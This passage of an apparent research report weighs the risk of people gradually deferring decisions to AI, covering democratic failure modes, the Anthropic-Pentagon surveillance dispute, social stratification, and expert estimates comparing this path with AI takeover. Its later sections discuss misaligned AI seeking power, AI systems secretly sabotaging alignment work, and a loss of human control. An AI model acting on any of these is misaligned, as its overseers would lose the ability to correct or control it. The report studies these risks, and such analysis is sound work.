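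A weakness of using the corridor to judge the deference path is that it allows for failure in either direction, so almost any bad outcome seems to confirm it. It is most useful as a warning against the simple remedy of taking AI away from the state, which would reduce one danger and might increase the other.

### Seven ways democratic institutions could fail

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, is more specific about what could go wrong. It treats government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, complaints and appeals, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. It describes seven ways AI could break the loop. The last column of the table applies the test of the country that checks everything.

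| Failure mode | What happens | Does it need deference? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people use a few similar AI models, and public debate contains fewer ways of seeing a problem | Yes, since people adopt the AI's framing |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden the views their users already hold | Partly, since the AI also follows the user |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written comments, complaints and appeals overwhelm agencies | No |
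| Epistemic flood | People produce plausible content faster than anyone can check it | No |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an important decision came about | Mostly, since somebody has to accept decisions without knowing the reasons |
| Normative centralisation | Governments that buy an AI also get its developer's values | Partly, since the defaults matter most where officials leave them alone |
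| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | No, replacing people is enough |

"Unauditable authority" matters most for civil liberties. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human officials can be opaque too, but give three reasons why AI is worse. A court can cross-examine an official to test whether her stated reasons are her real ones, but there is no reliable way to do this with an AI, whose written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. An AI can also make millions of decisions, far more than appeals and audits can cover. Finally, trade secrets or contracts may prevent outsiders from examining it. A woman denied rent support could face all three problems. She might get a fluent explanation that isn't the real one, wait a year for an appeal, and then learn that the supplier won't disclose how the software works.

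Rights can weaken even when nobody trusts an AI. If residents use chatbots to send an agency ten times as many appeals, the agency may limit them with longer forms, fees or narrower grounds for appeal. People with less money and time would find it hardest to appeal. The agency could instead use its own AI to sort the appeals, but then sorting errors would affect whose appeals are heard.

They say that all seven failures are already visible to some degree, but their evidence is uneven. For congested bureaucracy, for example, they point to activists who, without advanced AI, flooded American election offices with records requests after the 2020 election. This shows how easily an agency can be overwhelmed, and AI plausibly makes it easier, but it doesn't show that AI has overwhelmed one. For power concentration, they rely on the comparison with oil states and on trends in automation, and they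 describe autonomous weapons as still largely in development.

Four of the seven outcomes would occur at least partly because people defer to AI. Power concentration, which covers cheaper surveillance and the suppression of dissent, is among the three that would not. Evidence that a government is using AI to watch its opponents would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that anyone had stopped thinking for themselves.

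### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, publicly fought over surveillance, and people made every important decision in the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

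The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes each side's arguments. Anthropic thought AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also thought Claude was too unreliable to run lethal weapons without a human. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it.

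The government's case is stronger than it may first appear, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face uncertainty if a supplier they depend on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise a similar concern, that developers' values can bypass democratic decisions.

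On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth directed the department to label the company a supply-chain risk, and it did so under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The limits on Claude existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

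On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings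 that favoured the executive three times since 2018.

Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier that sets limits, so they don't settle how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Neither side deferred to an AI. The officials wanted fewer restrictions on a tool, and its maker warned them against relying on it too much. A promise by the department to check everything Claude produced would have answered part of Anthropic's worry about errors, but not its worry that the law permits too much.

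The dispute also shows that a supplier's refusal can achieve little alone. A contract protects the public only while the government needs that supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. Once one of them agrees to all lawful uses, only the law limits surveillance, and much of that law dates from when the government would have had to pay people to do the watching.

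## Tracing the effects on social stratification

Another prediction of the fourth link is that society will divide into people who control or can question AI and people who have to accept its decisions. *Stratification* means lasting differences in power and standing between groups. A difference in income isn't enough. A plumber may earn more than a junior lawyer, but the lawyer will find it easier to get an official to reconsider a decision. A gap that closes within a few years doesn't count either, since almost every new technology reaches some people first.

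AI could divide people by who owns it, who can use the strongest models, who can question its output, and who is judged using it. A person can be advantaged in one of these ways and disadvantaged in another. For example, a programmer with access to the strongest models might still have her mortgage application rejected by a bank's software.

| Line of division | The two sides | A sign that the division isn't forming |
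|---|---|---|
| Ownership | People who own AI companies and data centres, and people who live on wages | Wages keep their share of national income, or most households come to own a real stake |
| Access | People who use the strongest models, and people who make do with weaker ones | Restricted abilities reach everyone sooner, and users of cheap models do as well in deals and disputes |
| Questioning | People who can find and contest an AI's errors, and people who can't | People with little money or schooling catch planted errors and win appeals about as often as others |
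| Judgment | People whom other people judge, and people whom machines judge | Software judges rich and poor equally often, or anyone can get a human to read her file |

Only questioning and judgment depend much on deference. If officials and employers carefully checked every result, some AI investors would still be rich, and AI companies could still keep their strongest models for selected customers.

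### Ownership and work

When a company replaces a clerk with software, part of her wage goes to whoever owns the software. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents able to manage entire business processes could speed up a shift of national income from labour to capital.

Few people can join the owners by building a rival company. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. Epoch AI also put revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, higher than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Such companies can grow very large without employing many people. But revenue isn't profit, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest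 work*. These figures are stronger evidence that few can afford to compete than that the owners are already collecting what workers have lost.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. The finding comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a retraining initiative. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

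The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap, since interest rates rose and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that the decline began long before recent AI advances threatened many jobs. A narrower comparison points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. But some of these industries, such as software, had also hired unusually fast during the pandemic.

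Other studies find the harm among lower-paid workers. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses records of what people do with Claude to compare occupations with high and low AI use. After 2023, the high-use occupations had a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth and no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no significant effect for top earners. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm. Their method assumes that wages in the two groups would otherwise have moved together, which is doubtful for the lowest-paid workers, because their pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic and was likely to slow anyway.

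These findings imply different effects on stratification. If AI mainly removes office jobs for graduates, it will hurt many people whose parents were comfortable, and may reshuffle the existing classes more than it deepens them. If it mainly holds down low wages, the people who already had the least power will lose more of it. The McKinsey Global Institute's forecast resembles the second case. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, and about 60 percent of growing employment in the two highest-paid fifths. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move to other work could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential, which is easier to get for people with enough savings to take a year off.

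### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The two cost the same, so a large budget isn't enough to get Mythos.

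Outside these fields, the restriction takes away very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3 percent on one benchmark of scientific work and Fable scored 74.6 percent. But a small software company that can't pass the vetting is worse off, because it can't search its own code for security holes with the tool that larger companies use.

The United States government can also cut off access to both models. Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June 2026 under US export controls, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics and into national security. There are good reasons to keep a tool for finding security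 holes away from criminals, but the staff and patients of a Portuguese hospital that relies on an American model cannot vote for the government that can cut off their access.

The division that matters to most people is between free and paid models. Of the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, about 50 million pay, or roughly one in 18. The rest are at a disadvantage if the free version can't do what they need. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people with a weaker model did worse and didn't notice.

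Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and an AI agent, and the agents haggled over the employees' own belongings and closed deals without asking anyone. In two of the four rounds, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated the deals about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in those two rounds, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made for them.

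This was a small pilot among volunteers, run by a company that sells the stronger model. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early studies with the same pattern, but adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users. An agent that compares every shop's prices might save a poor family more money than its poor negotiating loses them.

### What falling prices change

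The strongest evidence against a lasting divide in access to AI is how quickly AI is getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

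At that rate, people with less money mostly have to wait for the same performance. Someone who can spend a hundredth of what a bank spends gets it after ln 100 ÷ ln 13 years, or about 22 months. This is a rough figure because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, also reach frontier performance after a delay. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

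The strongest models remain expensive, however. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the price per million input tokens (fragments of words) fell only from $10 to $8 with the new version. A two-year-old model may be good enough for writing a letter to the council, but in a negotiation it matters how the two sides compare, and a tenant with last year's best model could still lose to a landlord with this year's.

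AI has also narrowed gaps between workers. In a study first released in 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices and the least skilled, while the best workers hardly gained. Noy and Zhang found the same year that ChatGPT made professionals' writing more equal in quality. Sharp and colleagues doubt that this effect would last if employers moved to agents that do whole jobs with little human input. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the assistant helped novices do their jobs better, but an employer with a good enough agent may not hire novices.

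Cheap access could even widen the other three divisions. As AI gets cheaper, workers who own none of it become easier to replace. The experiments on beginners suggest that people don't learn to spot bad answers just by having cheap access to answers. At a fraction of a cent per applicant, even a landlord with three flats can afford to have software score everyone who enquires.

### Who can question the answer

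To question an AI's output, a person has to suspect that it is wrong, find the error, and get somebody to act on it. Education helps people suspect and find errors, and money helps them get somebody to act.

There is decent evidence that educated people use AI more. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American adults with a degree had used ChatGPT, compared with fewer than one in five of those with no education beyond high school. Use has spread quickly since then, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But these figures don't measure skill, and it's unclear whether people who start late catch up. Shaw and Nave found that weaker reasoners surrender more often, but this doesn't show that poorer or less educated people do, because reasoning scores don't measure social class.

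An experiment by Otis and colleagues comes closer. They gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Those whose businesses were already doing well tended to earn more with it, and those who were struggling did worse, apparently because the two groups chose to act on different advice. AI widened the gap between them even though they all had the same adviser. A more direct test would plant errors in AI advice about rent, tax or medicine and compare how often people of different incomes and schooling catch them.

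Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives are likely to depend most on AI agents. For example, a family without an accountant to check the AI's tax advice has only the AI to rely on.

Getting an institution to act is expensive. The 555 subpostmasters who defeated the Post Office over Horizon in 2019 needed commercial funders to bring the case. They settled for £57.75 million, but about £12 million remained after costs, or little more than £20,000 each.

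AI might bring that cost down. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can already have a chatbot find the relevant rule and draft her appeal. If poor applicants' success rates rise towards rich applicants' as more of them do this, AI will have weakened an old division between rich and poor. But the division will grow stronger if agencies respond to the increase in appeals by charging fees and narrowing the grounds for appeal.

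### Whom machines judge

Organisations use software to judge people when they have many applicants and lose little by rejecting a good one. A company looking for a finance director will interview each serious candidate for hours. If 5,000 people apply for 50 warehouse jobs there, software may reject most of them before anyone reads their applications. Benefit claimants face such systems more often than people who don't need benefits, as the Australian and Dutch scandals showed.

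In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy describe a society that governs people by measuring and ranking them. They call the result "rationalized stratification", a phrase that the law review essay *Every Relevant Detail* puts near the centre of the book's argument. A ranking based on what people have done seems deserved, so those at the bottom find it hard to object. Fourcade and Healy call a good data record *eigencapital*, because it brings its owner privileges such as cheap credit.

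Fourcade (2021) points out in *Ordinal citizenship* that twentieth-century governments provided education, healthcare and housing partly so that a person's standing wouldn't depend on wealth alone. Scoring people could undermine that aim even if no right is repealed, if everyone may apply for a good school or flat but only people with high scores are accepted.

The evidence is better for credit scores than for newer AI. *Subprime premium*, an essay on housing in post-apartheid South Africa, reports that credit scores came up repeatedly in conversations with township estate agents and bankers. No law now keeps a Black family out of a formerly white suburb, but a credit score can carry forward the effects of the poverty those laws caused.

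Still, the alternative to a credit score was often a bank manager who lent to people he knew socially. A machine can help an applicant who has ability but no connections. Opportunity@Work's *Skilled workers are finally gaining ground* (2026) treats it as undecided whether AI in hiring will expand or restrict skilled workers' access to jobs.

The effect on social stratification depends heavily on whether employers use the same hiring software. Suppose ten employers each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, all ten will reject her about once in 170,000 times (0.3¹⁰). If they all use one model that makes the same judgment every time, the chance that all ten reject her is 30 percent. Most labour markets are somewhere between the two. Researchers could find out where by following applicants rejected by one employer's software and counting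 how many got a similar job elsewhere.

### Whether the divisions would outlast a generation

The strong form of the scenario holds only if parents pass their social position on to their children. Nobody can observe that yet, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

Economists measure how closely children's incomes follow their parents' with the *intergenerational elasticity*, which many studies put at around 0.4 or 0.5 in the United States. At 0.4, if parents earn twice the average, their children can expect to earn about 2^0.4 times the average, or 32 percent more, and their grandchildren 12 percent more. If AI raised the elasticity to 0.7, a figure invented for illustration, the children's advantage would be 62 percent and the grandchildren's 40. Income leaves out much of power and standing, but a rise of that size would be a clear warning.

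Ownership is the easiest advantage to hand down, because children need no talent to inherit shares. The ability to question AI could also pass from parents to children. The gap would form early if expensive schools bought AI tutors that give hints, like the harmless version in Bastani's experiment, while other children had only tutors that give answers. Sharp and colleagues also expect well-off parents to use agents to improve their children's educational opportunities, adding to the advantages those children already have.

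The gap in access seems the least likely to last, given how fast prices fall, but low prices may not be enough to close it. In 1930, nearly 90 percent of American homes in cities had electricity, compared with about 10 percent of farms, according to Axios. Electricity was getting cheaper then too, but private companies saw little profit in running wires to scattered farms, and it took years of federal loans to connect them. Those farmers had votes, and the country needed their food. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states will come to need their citizens' labour less, people without access to AI may have only their votes to bargain with.

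## Comparing the likelihood of this path with AI takeover

How much attention the deference path deserves depends partly on whether it is more likely than an AI takeover. Nobody has a well-founded probability for either. Analysts can estimate the probability of each step in a path and multiply them, ask experts, or compare what would have to happen in each case. The last method is probably the most useful, because observers can check over time whether those things are happening.

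### Multiplying the links

If each of the five links has a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the full scenario has a 3 percent chance. At 70 percent per link it has a 17 percent chance, and at 90 percent it has a 59 percent chance. Two people who both call every link "likely" could therefore reach very different estimates if one means 70 percent and the other means 90.

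The result also depends on the number of links, which is up to whoever describes the path. Someone who cares only about whether people can take decisions back from AI can drop the fourth link, on surveillance and rights, while someone else might divide the same path into ten links, for instance by separating growing reliance from fading skills.

| Chance of each link | Four links | Five links | Ten links |
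|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 59% | 35% |

Splitting a step in two shouldn't change the overall probability, because a step with a 50 percent chance can become two steps with about a 71 percent chance each. But people who judge the steps one at a time may not raise their estimates enough, which makes the more detailed story seem less likely just because it has more steps.

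Multiplying the estimates is also correct only if each one assumes that the earlier links have already happened. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, companies and countries compete so fiercely that every link has a 90 percent chance. In the other, competition is mild and every link has a 10 percent chance. Each link then has a 50 percent chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives 3 percent. In the fiercely competitive future, though, the chance that all the links happen is 59 percent. That future has a 50 percent chance, so the true figure is about 30 percent, roughly ten times as high.

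One link can also make another less likely. If surveillance and unfair refusals anger voters, the fourth link reduces the chance of the fifth, and a calculation that left out their anger would overestimate the likelihood of the whole path.

The total can also depend heavily on the link with the least evidence. Suppose researchers established that each of the first four links was 90 percent likely. The full scenario would then have a 3 percent chance if the chance that people couldn't take back control of their decisions were 5 percent, and a 52 percent chance if it were 80 percent. More experiments with chatbots would do little to narrow this range.

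Estimates of takeover have the same weaknesses. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the case for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps. He gave the steps probabilities between 40 and 95 percent and multiplied them to get an overall estimate of about 5 percent. About a year later, he had raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the steps on each path but doesn't estimate a probability. In its sequence for paths that pass through a catastrophe, a hazardous process has serious effects in the world, the effects spread, and attempts to intervene fail. Civilisation then suffers a catastrophe, and people can't preserve or rebuild enough to recover. Its sequence for permanent disempowerment is shorter. People transfer important authority to AI, lose meaningful agency, and then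 lose every realistic way of restoring it, although they may survive and even prosper.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every step in these sequences needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that people have delegated decisions to AI doesn't show that they have lost meaningful agency, because they may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The disempowerment sequence has fewer steps, but that alone doesn't make it more likely. The more important difference is that people could lose their agency without a disaster to warn them, whereas the other sequence includes a point at which almost everyone can see that something has gone badly wrong.

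### Asking 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026.

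For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would take additional precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI at about 17 percent without new precautions and 9 percent with them. The study's closest match to the deference path is "loss of human agency and autonomy". MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines this to include delegating key decisions to AI in a way that could leave people disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled".

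With precautions, loss of agency has a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, since all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more and only five others stayed above 10. That puts it within about four percentage points of misalignment, above or below. The uncertainty ranges that Saeri and colleagues give for the five most severe risks without precautions are each 9 to 13 points wide, so a gap of about four points or less is weak evidence that either risk is greater.

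A separate category, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers excessive trust in AI and emotional dependence on it. It ranked 20th of the 24 risks in severity, but 8th when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, which could include risks outside their own field. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have come to mind more easily, or that the experts worried about things the severity scale didn't fully capture. The experts also disagreed widely about which risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27 percent of the experts chose them, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

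Extreme concentration of power, Davidson's preferred comparison, ranked much higher on both lists, coming second among the experts' concerns and fourth in severity. The experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 18 percent without new precautions and 11 percent with them. To help explain why precautions didn't reduce such risks further, Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people have influence partly because societies need their labour.

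The experts' written comments show that they had different harms in mind when rating the same risk. For loss of agency, one was thinking of suicides among people who depend on chatbots for emotional support. Another gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, falling to 5 percent with precautions, because gradual disempowerment could cause failures that cheap measures seldom address. Averaging such answers doesn't give the chance of either outcome.

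### Why these figures count against slow harm

The experts were estimating harm by 2030. In the illustration of a democracy that hands its benefit decisions to AI, the new government tries to take them back only after the scandal of 2032. Even an expert certain that this attempt would fail would have had no reason to include the failure in that estimate.

A short forecast horizon can even reverse which path looks more likely. Suppose takeover has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, while the deference path takes at least ten years but has a 60 percent chance of being completed within 25. Over five years, takeover has about a 10 percent chance and the deference path has none. Over 25 years, takeover has about a 40 percent chance, so the deference path is more likely. These numbers are invented, but a five-year forecast will understate the risk from any process that takes ten years.

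One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern partly for this reason. The expert suspected that people would neglect it over the next five years, which might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes. After that, society might depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong.

The comparison also depends on how catastrophe is defined. The full severity scale published by the research group MIT FutureTech classifies an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, authoritarian lock-in or a total surveillance state. The scale has separate columns for rights, democratic norms and privacy, but none for people's ability to make their own decisions. In the invented democracy, elections stay free and the economy may well grow. The AI's refusal of support to 30,000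 sick people would probably count as "substantial", the middle of the five levels.

The financial threshold can also make a risk look worse than it is. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their losses would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. A misaligned AI that cost banks $100 billion would also meet the threshold without taking control of anything. The experts' 17 percent for misalignment therefore covers more than takeover, and is probably well above what they would have given for takeover alone.

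Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, while "superforecasters", whose earlier forecasts had been unusually accurate, put it at about 0.4 percent.

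### What earlier surveys asked

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 AI safety and governance researchers. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. The scenarios included a single superintelligent system taking control, each half of Christiano's "What failure looks like", war, and misuse. The median respondent gave the superintelligent system and the two halves of Christiano's scenario a combined probability of 50 percent.

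The first half of Christiano's scenario was the closest option to the deference path, but it involves misaligned AI, so someone worried about deference to well-aligned AI would have had to choose "other". The percentages are also conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so they don't measure how likely one is.

In a much larger survey in 2023, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 percent. Other participants estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, although this narrower possibility should be less likely. The survey shows how much the wording matters, but it is little help in comparing the two paths because its question covers both.

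### Whether people would notice and respond

Davidson makes one of the few direct comparisons, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that scenarios in which developers solve alignment and all humans still lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He describes his notes as very rough and based on a couple of days' reading and thinking.

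Davidson's guess of a tenfold difference applies only if alignment succeeds and even the people who run the leading countries and AI companies lose power, so it covers less of the deference path than it may seem to. If most people lose control of their affairs while a few executives and officials keep theirs, he counts the result as concentration of power. That an official could still overrule the software wouldn't much comfort a woman who has been refused rent support. Davidson also thinks AI that is somewhat misaligned, but doesn't seek power, might be able to disempower everyone gradually.

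Davidson thinks those leaders would be hard to disempower because there are only dozens of them and they would have truthful AI assistants. The assistants would warn them if they were about to lose control, and could help them reach agreements to prevent it. Each leader would also have a reason to keep these agreements, because they would have to deal with each other repeatedly.

He also thinks people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges. By the time a takeover or coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful opponents will be fighting back. A gradual loss of control gives people time to study what is happening, and by then they will have better AI to help. He concludes that most of the work on this problem can wait.

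Finally, Davidson doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long. Millions of AI systems could be working on alignment, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would improve the next. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be a takeover. He accepts that there could be a middle case, where the systems don't try to stop people from improving them but aren't motivated to help either.

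Kulveit and his co-authors have answered several of these points. Kulveit thinks part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose control gradually if an aligned AI is one that does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI carries out what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson replied that even if AI were aligned only in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the disagreement.

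It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit expects a government agency's AI to serve the agency rather than the person nominally in charge of it. He compares that person to the British monarch, in whose name the state still collects taxes. Medieval kings had a large say in setting those taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has very little say in either. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

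The comparison with kings is good evidence that a formal title can outlast its power, but poor evidence that people can lose power without noticing, because the kings noticed. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who refused.

The co-authors' answer about competition is stronger. Leaders may understand what they are giving up and do it anyway. One might accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and then letting an AI take over. Once some leaders accept such a deal, others may have to accept it too or fall behind. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously right. But Davidson thinks coordination would be fairly easy, since governments can regulate companies and few countries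 lead in AI.

Truthful advice from an AI keeps leaders informed, but competition may still push them to hand over decisions. Suppose a minister asks her AI whether to slow her country's handover of decisions to AI. The AI might tell her, correctly, that she would lose the next election if her country slowed down alone. She would need an agreement with other countries, which the AI's advice can't provide.

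Kulveit also doubts that wealth or high office protects people from bad ideas. He points out that anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence some of the richest people in the world. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it will help shape what they want, including whether they want to be warned. In Davidson's own attempt to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, people who see the problem use less AI and start fewer AI companies, partly because they object to what is happening. Their share of the economy then shrinks, which leaves them less able to do anything about the problem.

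Past cases give each side some support. The Home Office dropped its visa software after a charity challenged it, much as Davidson would expect. In the Horizon scandal, subpostmasters noticed the false shortfalls very early, but for nearly twenty years the people who could have stopped the prosecutions didn't believe them. Anyone who expects society to deal with such problems as they emerge should therefore explain whose complaints will be acted on.

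### The view that this path is the default

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers gradual disempowerment far more likely than Davidson does. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they have to keep control in Phase 2, when AI outperforms them at essentially everything. He thinks they will lose control by default, because people, companies and governments that give AI more control will outcompete those that give it less. This can happen without AI systems disobeying anyone or conspiring with each other.

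Mowshowitz is pessimistic about coordination because he thinks it would be much harder to stop people from using advanced AI than to stop companies from developing it. If countries can't agree to pause development, he sees no reason to expect them to restrict use. He also doubts that rules requiring human oversight would help much, because the humans would know that the AI made better decisions than they did, and anyone who argued with it or slowed it down would risk being replaced.

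Mowshowitz's argument supports only part of the deference path, because it would hold even if nobody trusted AI. It is also weaker for organisations that change slowly or have no rivals, such as a town's only licensing office. For it to apply to a whole society, competition between countries would have to push such offices to change, or politicians would have to impose the change to save money.

Mowshowitz also thinks the point of no return could come soon. He quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 thought that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but that an irrecoverable loss of control might be only one to five years away. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and doesn't rule out that the point has already passed. But the forecast can't be tested if nobody can tell whether that has happened.

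Mowshowitz's claim is about what happens if Phase 1 goes well, so he could be right even if gradual disempowerment is unlikely overall. Someone might think there is a 90 percent chance that takeover or misuse will destroy human control first, and that gradual disempowerment is certain otherwise. They would then put its total probability at 10 percent. Someone who otherwise agreed but put the chance of takeover or misuse at 20 percent would get 80 percent. A low estimate for the deference path may therefore reflect pessimism about takeover rather than confidence that people will stay in charge.

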